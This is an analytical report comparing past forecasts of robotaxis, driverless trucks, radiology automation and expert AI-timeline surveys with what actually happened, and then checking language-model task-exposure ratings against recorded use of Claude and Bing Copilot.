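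The fares explain much more. Arbib and Seba expected a ride to cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, compared with 65 cents for a new petrol car and 34 cents for running one already paid off. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. If those rides averaged about 4 miles, like Waymo's rides across California, passengers paid around $5 a mile, about 30 times the forecast.

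Part of this is due to scarcity. Arbib and Seba assumed that fierce competition would push fares down towards cost, but Waymo has had few or no driverless competitors in most of its cities. Their cost estimate is also too low. They calculated a cost of 15.9 cents for each mile the vehicle drives, then quoted 16 cents as the price per mile to the passenger, which would only cover the cost if the car always had a rider. Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, because cars drive to the next pickup, wait for demand or prepare for new areas. Spreading the cost over the other 52.1 percent raises it to 30.5 cents per mile with a rider.

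The price of the car also matters. Arbib and Seba's depreciation figure of 6 cents a mile over 500,000 miles implies a $30,000 car, and they estimate that each additional $10,000 adds 2 cents a mile. Waymo doesn't publish what its cars cost, so the $100,000 in the table is only an illustration.

| | Cents per mile with a passenger |
|---|---|
| RethinkX, central case for 2021 | 15.9 |
| Same, with 47.9% of miles empty | 30.5 |
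| Same, with a $100,000 car | 57.4 |
| RethinkX: running a paid-off petrol car | 34 |
| RethinkX: buying a new petrol car | 65 |

Once empty miles are included, a robotaxi is barely cheaper than a car someone already owns, and with a more expensive vehicle it costs much more. The calculation still leaves out the remote staff who help the cars, whom Arbib and Seba do not list as a separate cost. Waymo's remote staff stepped in about 162,000 times during the quarter, or 4 times per 100 rides.

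The price of a car is an input, since anyone with the invoices can look it up. The model left out empty miles, remote staff and the lack of competitors, so those omissions are model errors. Regulation slowed Waymo in California, which did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023 and approved a much larger area in August 2026. But Arizona was permissive from the start, and Phoenix still has fewer than half as many Waymo cars as San Francisco. Regulation therefore explains where Waymo grew better than it explains why the total is so small.

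Zimmer's forecast holds up a little better. He predicted that city-dwellers would give up their cars once autonomous rides cost less than owning a car. No city has met that condition, so his rule is untested.

### Trucks without drivers

The International Transport Forum, a think tank with 57 member countries, described four scenarios for the adoption of driverless trucks and stated that they were "not probabilistic forecasts". In the slowest, driverless trucks do not reach public roads in the next 20 years. In the fastest, they run on half of long-distance routes from 2021 and in cities from 2022. The two in between start in 2028 and 2030. It estimated that Europe and the US would need about 6.4 million truck drivers in 2030 without the technology, and that between 3.4 and 4.4 million of those jobs would become redundant if it spread quickly.

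The public announcement of the forecast left out much of the condition. In *Driverless trucks* (2017), the IRU, the road transport industry's international body, said that automated trucks "could reduce the demand for drivers by 50-70%" by 2030. The word "could" keeps that sentence true, but readers would be unlikely to guess that one of the four scenarios involves no driverless trucks.

None of the four scenarios has come about. Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025, too late for the fastest scenario and too early for the others. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that Aurora had five trucks in its fleet that October. According to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), its trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and one freight carrier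 had agreed to buy 500 vehicles. In July, Aurora (2026) said it expected to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year.

In the Forum's estimate, the share of driving jobs lost is roughly the share of freight that driverless trucks carry. If each of the 200 trucks ran day and night and did the work of three drivers, they would replace 600 people. The Forum counted 2.4 million heavy-truck drivers in the US in 2015, so rerunning its estimate with these numbers gives a loss of about 0.03 percent, too small to see in any statistic. By BLS's narrower definition, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.8 million in 2014 to about 2.2 million in 2024. Almost all of the gap between that record and the fast scenarios therefore comes from errors in the inputs.

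As in the accounts clerks example, a rerun at such low adoption hardly tests the rule linking trucks to jobs. The rule could still fail once there are 200,000 trucks, for example because cheaper haulage brings more freight or someone has to do the loading and paperwork.

Driverless trucks were late because it took years to make them reliable enough to run without anyone in the cab. In October 2016 a truck from the start-up Otto made a test run with nobody at the wheel on the motorway section, though in light traffic, good weather and with a police escort. Reaching the necessary reliability took nine more years. The law can't be the main reason for the delay in Texas, which legalised driving without a human in 2017 but got its first commercial service eight years later. Paxton points out that trucks are fast and need a long distance to stop, so a rare failure can be catastrophic, and that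 liability is much less clear when there is no driver to blame. Breakdown rules also require someone to put out warning flares, so Aurora had to develop warning lights that do the job without a driver.

In 2016 and 2017, many forecasters treated a truck's successful trial as a sign of when a product would be ready. Liability widened the gap between trial and product, because a company that must pay for every crash needs far more proof than an engineer running a demonstration. Late technology and the omission of liability are therefore not fully separate explanations for why the truck forecasts were wrong, and any percentage split between them would be made up.

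Regulation did matter in California, which only recently changed its rules to allow driverless trucks. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and its rival Kodiak received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed. The Forum had listed regulation, liability and lobbying as possible barriers.

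### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton said at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes the forecast. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He considered it obvious that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The five-year mark passed in 2021, and the ten-year mark has just passed.

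That statement contains a claim about capability and implies one about jobs. The capability claim has held up fairly well, at least for some kinds of scan. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists then read most of the low-risk ones once instead of twice. Compared with standard double reading, this method detected 29 percent more cancers, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial tested software and doctors together, so it doesn't show that software alone is better, but it does show that software can take over a large part of the reading in one important field.

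Hospitals could also buy the software. According to Chicago Booth Review, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen images and help to draft reports. Clearance only allows a product to be sold and doesn't show how many radiologists use it. When the European Society of Radiology surveyed its members in 2024, 48 percent of respondents were using AI, up from 20 percent in 2018. Only a small fraction of members replied, and AI enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

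The claim about jobs failed. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, listed about 31,000 radiologists in 2014 and 36,000 in 2023. Their average pay was about 48 percent higher in 2025 than in 2015, or roughly a tenth higher after inflation. The American College of Radiology calls the radiologist shortage a "crisis", and some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2024 that the country had 29 percent fewer radiologists than it needed.

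Even if software had read every kind of scan better than doctors from 2021, as Hinton predicted, the jobs forecast would still have depended on the assumption that hospitals would then stop employing radiologists. Evidence from places where software already does much of the reading is against that assumption. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models in radiology by 2025, and it employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

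The rule omits radiologists' other tasks and changes in the number of scans. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, discuss them with other doctors and sign the report. If reading takes 40 percent of a radiologist's time and software cuts it everywhere by the 44 percent seen in the Swedish trial, each scan needs about 18 percent less of a radiologist's time. A 21 percent rise in the number of scans would then use up the entire saving. Ageing populations need more scans, and quicker reading makes it easier to order them.

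The radiology forecast used the wrong model, though its input was roughly right. The truck forecasts had the wrong input, and nobody has been able to test their model. Correcting the date in both would make the forecast for truck drivers much better but would barely improve the one for radiologists.

The model error could also have done more harm. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished radiology training in about 2025, during the shortage. If universities and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the backlogs would now be longer.

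### Early or wrong?

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark was only about image analysis, and that it was wrong on timing but not on direction. RethinkX can make a similar reply. Its *Transport-as-a-Service* page still forecasts that such services will provide 95 percent of passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, a period that has hardly begun if "approval" means approval everywhere.

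The reply that the forecasts were early is reasonable for trucks, where the capability arrived in 2025 instead of 2021 and Aurora's business is growing quickly from a tiny base. It is weaker for robotaxis, because of what happened in Phoenix, and weaker still for radiology, where much of the technology arrived within Hinton's window. People can defend any forecast as early indefinitely unless they specify what should happen by when, and 2030 is a sensible date to check.

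For robotaxis, the starting point most generous to Arbib and Seba is August 2026, when California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties. A diffusion curve that rises from 0.02 percent of driving in that month to 95 percent ten years later passes 2 percent in mid-2030, about 90 times today's share. To reach 2 percent by then, Waymo and its competitors would have to triple their traffic every year, but Waymo's rides in California grew by half in the year to September. If robotaxis carry 2 percent of the state's traffic by mid-2030, Arbib and Seba were early. At Waymo's current growth rate, the share would be about 0.1 percent.

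The main forecast in the truck scenarios, that driverless trucks would remove 3.4 million jobs by 2030, can no longer come true. Even if each truck did the work of three people, it would take more than 1.1 million of them. Aurora's manufacturing partner was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October 2026. At that rate, Aurora would have about 4,000 by the end of 2030, enough to replace 12,000 drivers, or half a percent of the American total. A more modest version of the forecast could still come true. The evidence for it would be tens of thousands of driverless trucks and, on the routes they serve, falling driver numbers while the amount of freight holds steady. If freight on those routes grows so much that local drivers gain as many jobs as long-distance drivers lose, the Forum's rule will have failed despite the spread of driverless trucks.

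For Hinton's forecast to come true, hospitals would have to let software issue reports without a doctor's signature, as the EU has permitted for some normal chest X-rays since 2022, and then hire fewer radiologists while waiting times fall. A rising number of cleared radiology products won't show whether the forecast is right, because that number has risen throughout the shortage. The forecast will have been wrong, rather than just early, if software signs off most routine scans in 2030 and hospitals are still competing for radiologists.

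## Expert surveys from 2016 to 2026

Forecasts for truck drivers and radiologists started from the date by which a machine would be good enough. Forecasters often get such dates by surveying the people who build the machines, and models of employment use them as input assumptions. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led the best-known of these surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. She also asked about whole occupations, and those answers may show what respondents assume about the link between tasks and jobs.

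### How answers become a date

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies (21 percent). The second survey, in 2022, covered the same conferences and got 738 replies. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, extended the third survey, in 2023, to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 replies (15 percent). Each respondent estimated when a few milestones from a list of 32 (39 in 2023) would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year if it chose to, so the estimates concern capability, not adoption.

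Half the respondents received probabilities and supplied years, for example the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 50 percent. The other half received years and supplied probabilities, for example the chance of reaching it within 20 years. Each person gave three answers per milestone. Grace's team fitted a smooth rising curve F to each person's answers and averaged the curves of all N respondents:

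F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The published median is the year in which this average reaches 0.5. It can differ considerably from a typical respondent's answer. In 2016, the median answers for the automation of all jobs were 50 years for a 10 percent chance and 100 years for a 50 percent chance. The averaged curve reached 10 percent after 20 years and 50 percent after 122, because a minority who gave very early dates lowered the first figure and a minority who gave very late dates raised the second. In 2023, some people answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years.

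The two forms of the question are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers. In 2023, a random half of the respondents supplied years, and they gave machines that can do every task a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. The other half supplied probabilities, which put the same 50% chance 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, and their headline date of 2047 falls between the two.

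### Essays, mathematics, code, trucks and shops

The table gives the published medians for seven milestones. The 2023 respondents gave the three milestones marked "by 2033" at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | By 2033 | Reached by 2023 |
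| Write simple Python programs from a description and examples | 2024 | By 2033 | Reached in 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 | Reached by 2026, judging by a similar contest |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 | Partly reached |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help | Not asked | 2050 | Reached in October 2026 |
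| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Later than 2027 | Pending |
| Do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people | 2031 | Later than 2031 | Pending |

AI managed both essays and simple code about three years earlier than forecast, a modest error for a forecast made in 2016. The forecast dates for the mathematics tasks were wrong by decades. The nearest evidence for the Putnam is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that the systems of two Chinese companies earned perfect scores there. The Putnam covers university material, but AI systems have since proved research results far beyond it.

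The open-problem milestone required a machine to work without further human input, which rules out some of 2026's famous proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) meets this requirement. An internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, and the result refuted a leading conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The 2023 respondents had given such a result a 50% chance of arriving within 27 years, and it came in three. The theorem milestone is harder to score because it also requires the machine to come up with the theorems. The best-known results of 2026 settled questions that people had posed, so on a strict reading this milestone has not yet been met.

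In 2016 researchers expected machines to drive trucks by 2027, 23 years before they matched the best students at the Putnam, but machines reached the Putnam milestone first. The few driverless trucks on the road are still far from doing the whole job better and more cheaply than human drivers, and with 2027 so close, that forecast will probably prove too early. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected the automation of truck drivers and retail salespeople later than respondents in 2016 did.

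### How the scoring changes the score

In June 2023 the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. He counted six that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, and concluded that the respondents had been "just right". He then graded the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions word for word. By his count machines had reached nine milestones, all earlier than forecast, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of happening so early. Machines had reached some of the nine before the survey took place. Respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had beaten champions in 2019.

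Alexander attributes much of this to people making up an answer on the spot, so their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace's team asked respondents for the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of being able to sort unfamiliar images into classes, and the answer was 2020. Asked instead for the chance that AI could do this by 2026, respondents also said 50 percent.

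Alexander's scorecard also depends on how the answers are combined. He gives the 2016 median for school essays as 2023, the year in which he counts the milestone as reached, so the forecast looks exactly right. The median that Grace and colleagues published was 2026. Most of Alexander's dates are 5, 10, 20 or 50 years after 2016, so they are probably medians of individual answers, not the years in which the averaged probability curve reaches 50%. By the published medians, at least nine of the 11 milestones that he counts as reached came early, one came on time, and three or four others were overdue. These results seem to show a clear tendency to expect progress too late, although Alexander saw none.

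The measured accuracy of a forecast also depends on the rules for deciding that a machine has reached a milestone. Alexander calls this grading "hard and subjective". He marks transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a short video as achieved in his table for 2016, but as still to come in his table for 2022. Under the stricter grading, the number of milestones from the 2016 survey that arrived earlier than forecast falls from six to four.

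Alexander's June 2023 count of nine early milestones and none late was also made too soon to find any late ones, because the earliest median in his 2022 table is 2024. A fairer test looks only at milestones whose median date has passed, since machines should have reached about half of those if the forecasts were well calibrated. By the published 2016 medians, about eight milestones were due by the end of 2023, and machines had reached about half. This supports Alexander's kinder verdict on the 2016 respondents for near dates, but it doesn't test the distant ones, such as 2050 for the Putnam.

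The 2022 respondents still did badly. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something hard but not hopeless, and give the same answer whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between a fixed date and one that always stays the same distance away. If he is right, the fault lies in the respondents' rule for turning difficulty into years, and better information about current AI would only partly fix it. Respondents also ranked the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

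### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace's team asked about human-level AI in two ways, both concerning feasibility rather than adoption. One group of respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another estimated when machines could be built to perform every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation | Gap |
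|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is only a list of tasks, the date for automating all occupations can't be later than the date for automating all tasks. One reading is that AI researchers see a job as a bundle of tasks that can outlast the automation of each one, which is a different structural model from the one used by the consultancies and Hinton. What has happened to radiologists supports the researchers' model.

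The 2016 answers on single occupations somewhat support this reading. Respondents expected machines to do every task in 45 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to last 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. Although they knew that job well, they put its automation decades after machines could do all of its tasks.

Several other explanations need testing. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". If so, respondents should have named physical occupations as the last to be automated. But the most common answers fell under computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, and science, with 77, so this explanation looks weak.

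Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference could explain the gap only if the other respondents expected a great deal of disruption. For example, people might put an 80 percent chance on machines being able to do everything within 93 years (by 2116) if science continues undisturbed. To lower that to 50 percent, they would need to see a 37.5 percent chance of a disruption that holds AI back for the rest of that period, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Many respondents did worry about catastrophes, but that is a large effect to attribute to leaving an assumption out of the question.

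The order of the questions is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when four particular ones would be automated, then thought of one likely to be among the last, and then estimated when all occupations would be automated. Those asked about tasks were not prompted to think of the hardest case. Some respondents may also have taken the question to be about adoption, despite the instructions.

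The gap between the task and occupation forecasts also suggests an effect of wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task within 4 years and every occupation within 14 years. They gave a 50 percent chance for 24 and 93 years. The occupation forecasts were 3.5 to 4 times as far away at both probabilities. If respondents believed that reorganising work into machine-run jobs takes a few decades after the machines arrive, they would have added a similar number of years at both probabilities. The similar ratios look more like the effect of a question that makes everything feel further off.

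The wording of the questions probably explains more of the gap than any considered theory of jobs. Different people answered the two questions, so we can't tell whether any one respondent held both views. Asking the same people both questions in random order, and having them explain any difference, would tell us more than another 2,000 replies. A third method gives another reason to distrust the occupation date. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far AI had come towards human level in their own fields. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations.

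Someone who wants to know when machines could do all paid work can quote the same survey for 2047 or 2116. For a modeller, the choice between these dates matters more than most of the parameters in the model.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores.

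All four AI results that it singles out concern capability.

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

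Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Language models improving faster than people expected drove all four results, so they don't amount to four separate mistakes.

The tournament had no AI adoption question with a known outcome. The closest results concern other technologies, where the forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, while the actual cost was $7.50. These outcomes depend on building plants and finding customers, as AI adoption does, but they are weak evidence about software that anyone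 with a browser can use.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. In its occupational projections, BLS had similar trouble beating a rule that assumed unchanged shares.

### A panel that answers every month

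The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put new questions to AI scientists, economists, industry staff, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a US foundation offered a million dollars each. AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This doesn't make the 60 percent forecast wrong, but the proof came about one year into the 15 years the experts had allowed.

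A second capability question concerns the *time horizon* of AI models, which the research non-profit METR defines as the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes with a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best horizon at 80 percent success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. More than four fifths of the growth expected for the rest of the year had arrived in under three weeks. The final result cannot be lower than that figure, so the forecast is unlikely to have been much too high.

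LEAP has also asked experts to forecast adoption, but scores for those forecasts aren't available yet. Its capability results can't show whether the same experts predict adoption better or worse than capabilities.

The panel has also had trouble framing its questions. For artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all desk work, respondents forecast whether more than half of the panel will one day agree that it exists. This gives a vague event a clear way to settle, but it means respondents are forecasting other people's opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader found that it had misdescribed a question of this type. The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse. If every respondent expects 30 percent of the panel to call progress rapid,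 that does not mean they give rapid progress a 30 percent chance.

### Benchmarks and revenue one year ahead

The clearest comparison of capability and use comes from a smaller survey. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most worked in or near AI and were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

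| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
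| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The capability forecasts were close, except for a clear underestimate in security and a smaller one in office tasks. The revenue forecast was almost 50 percent too low, even though the forecasters were already more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey used $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, and the stale starting figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally, by factors of 1.36 and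 1.40.

Revenue can rise without more firms or workers using AI if existing customers use far more of it, as may have happened with the coding agents that became popular in 2025. So the survey shows that these forecasters underestimated spending on AI, but it doesn't show that they underestimated adoption.

### How fast a capability figure goes stale

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

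An analyst modeling freelance work in late 2025 could reasonably have assumed that machines could do one project in 40. Thirteen months later, that figure was too low by a factor of more than 16, as was every model output proportional to it. No measure of adoption, such as the World Economic Forum's series on machines' share of work, has changed nearly that fast.

An analyst who uses the index has to specify the model as well as the date. In the same table, Anthropic gave about 21 percent for two other leading models, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two analysts who looked up the index on the same day could therefore enter figures that differ by a factor of two, if one used the best model and the other used one of the next two.

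Surveys are published too slowly to keep up with such changes. The journal version of Grace's 2023 survey appeared in October 2025, two years after the respondents answered and in the same month that the Remote Labor Index began at 2.5 percent. Readers who took the survey's forecast dates as current expert opinion were relying on views formed in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

### Too cautious about machines, too hopeful about use?

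A 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is only weak evidence that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly people will use it. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical predictions, such as chatbots that turn into agents, held up, while most of its political and cultural ones did not. But the scenario is one person's forecast, and political predictions are different from predictions about adoption.

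Experts underestimated AI progress in mathematics and language, badly when they looked more than a few years ahead, but they overestimated it for physical work. Respondents in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by 2022, and Alexander still listed that as unachieved in mid-2023. Over a single year, people who followed the benchmarks closely had no strong bias in either direction.

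Expert surveys provide almost no evidence that forecasters overestimated adoption. Grace's team told its survey respondents to ignore adoption, and the tournament has not yet resolved a question about it. The overestimates come from other people, such as the employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys and the companies that promised robotaxis. Comparing researchers' errors on capability with employers' errors on adoption therefore mixes differences between the groups with differences between the subjects. The only experts with a scored forecast of something close to adoption, the 421 in the AI Digest survey, underestimated revenue.

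A proper test needs the same people to forecast both a capability and its use for the same date. LEAP is set up to allow this, because its members answer questions on both. The tournament's next outcomes, due in 2030, include the share of adults in rich countries who work or look for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. Both are much closer to economic output than a mathematics test score is, though neither measures AI adoption directly.

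## Language-model exposure scores checked against recorded use

For language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, researchers can compare early judgements of capability with records of use. In early 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated which tasks in US jobs these models could speed up (*GPTs are GPTs*). Anthropic and Microsoft have since published records of what people use the models for, and statisticians have continued to count US jobs.

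### From a task list to a score

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used. For each task, the raters asked whether a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality, and gave it a label:

- E0 if the model would save little time or make the result worse
- E1 if a chatbot alone would halve the time
- E2 if it would take extra software, built on top of the model, to halve the time

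Tasks that need a model to handle images count as E2. The researchers rated some of the work, people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated the rest, and GPT-4 made a separate set of ratings.

An occupation's score can be calculated from its task labels in three ways. α counts only E1 tasks. β, which most researchers use, also counts E2 tasks at half the weight of E1 tasks, and ζ counts both equally. Tasks that O\*NET marks as core to the job count twice as much as the others.

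Marketing managers make a convenient example. The table shows four of their tasks, with labels and weights chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse market research | E1 | 2 |
| Develop marketing strategy | E2 | 2 |
| Advise on product specifications | E2 | 2 |
| Coordinate trade shows | E0 | 1 |

The weights sum to 7, so α is 2/7, or 29 percent, β is (2 + ½ × 4)/7, or 57 percent, and ζ is 6/7, or 86 percent. None of these is the share of the job that AI will take over, since a manager whose every task was E1 might still have half the work left to do.

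Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. They did not predict when firms would adopt language models or distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

Other researchers built scores without rating tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues used crowdsourced judgements to link progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. Their scores average zero and, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), range from −2.67 to 1.53 across 774 occupations. The scores can rank occupations by exposure, but they don't give the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed. Michael Webb searched AI patents for verb-noun pairs that also appear in task descriptions, so his score depends on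 what inventors chose to patent.

Epoch AI compared exposure measures and found little agreement, except that all the AI-based ones rate managers and professionals as more exposed than the older automation scores do. Eloundou and colleagues reported a closer match, with earlier measures and wages together explaining 60 to 72 percent of the variation in their own scores. Even so, two forecasters could start from quite different lists of exposed jobs.

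### What people used Claude and Copilot for

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's model Claude to sort a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 into O\*NET tasks. It counted a task as in use if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. About 36 percent of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11 percent in at least half, and 4 percent in at least three quarters. Marketing managers showed use in 50 percent of their tasks, including market research and strategy but not product specifications or trade shows.

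In 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared four rounds of such data with the 2023 ratings. The table shows their result next to each label's share of all tasks, taken from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026).

| Rating in 2023 | Share of O\*NET tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| E1, a chatbot alone is enough | 14% | 68% |
| E2, needs extra software or images | 41% | 29% |
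| E0, not exposed | 45% | 3% |

So the ratings were very good at identifying work for which people would hardly use a chatbot at all.

Microsoft's data show a similar pattern. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They scored each occupation by whether people used Copilot for its typical activities, how often Copilot completed the requests, and how much of each activity it could cover. The employment-weighted correlation between these scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues was 0.73, so each set accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings were too low for proofreaders and software developers. They also tied exposure closely to high pay, whereas the correlation with wages in Microsoft's data was only 0.13.

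Some work rated as highly exposed to language models showed little recorded use. Massenkoff and McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but that Claude covered only 33 percent. The 2023 ratings gave the top label to authorising drug refills and passing prescriptions to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this. Paralegals had a 2023 score of 0.53, while Microsoft's score for legal support workers, the group that includes them, was 0.06.

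A low figure may only mean that people do the work with another product. Mouchel and colleagues point out that legal professionals rely on specialist services, which neither company's records cover. Handa and colleagues also left out business customers. The records can also overstate use, because the companies see the conversation but not the user's job. A question from someone on a diet, for example, can count as work for dietitians.

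Massenkoff and McCrory then built a score for each occupation from recorded use. It counts a task only if Claude users did it often enough at work and the 2023 ratings had called it feasible. Mouchel and colleagues object that such a score can never contradict an E0 rating, which makes it a poor test of the ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a hybrid score of this type can't serve as independent evidence of adoption. The objection doesn't apply to the table above, because the table counts use under all three labels.

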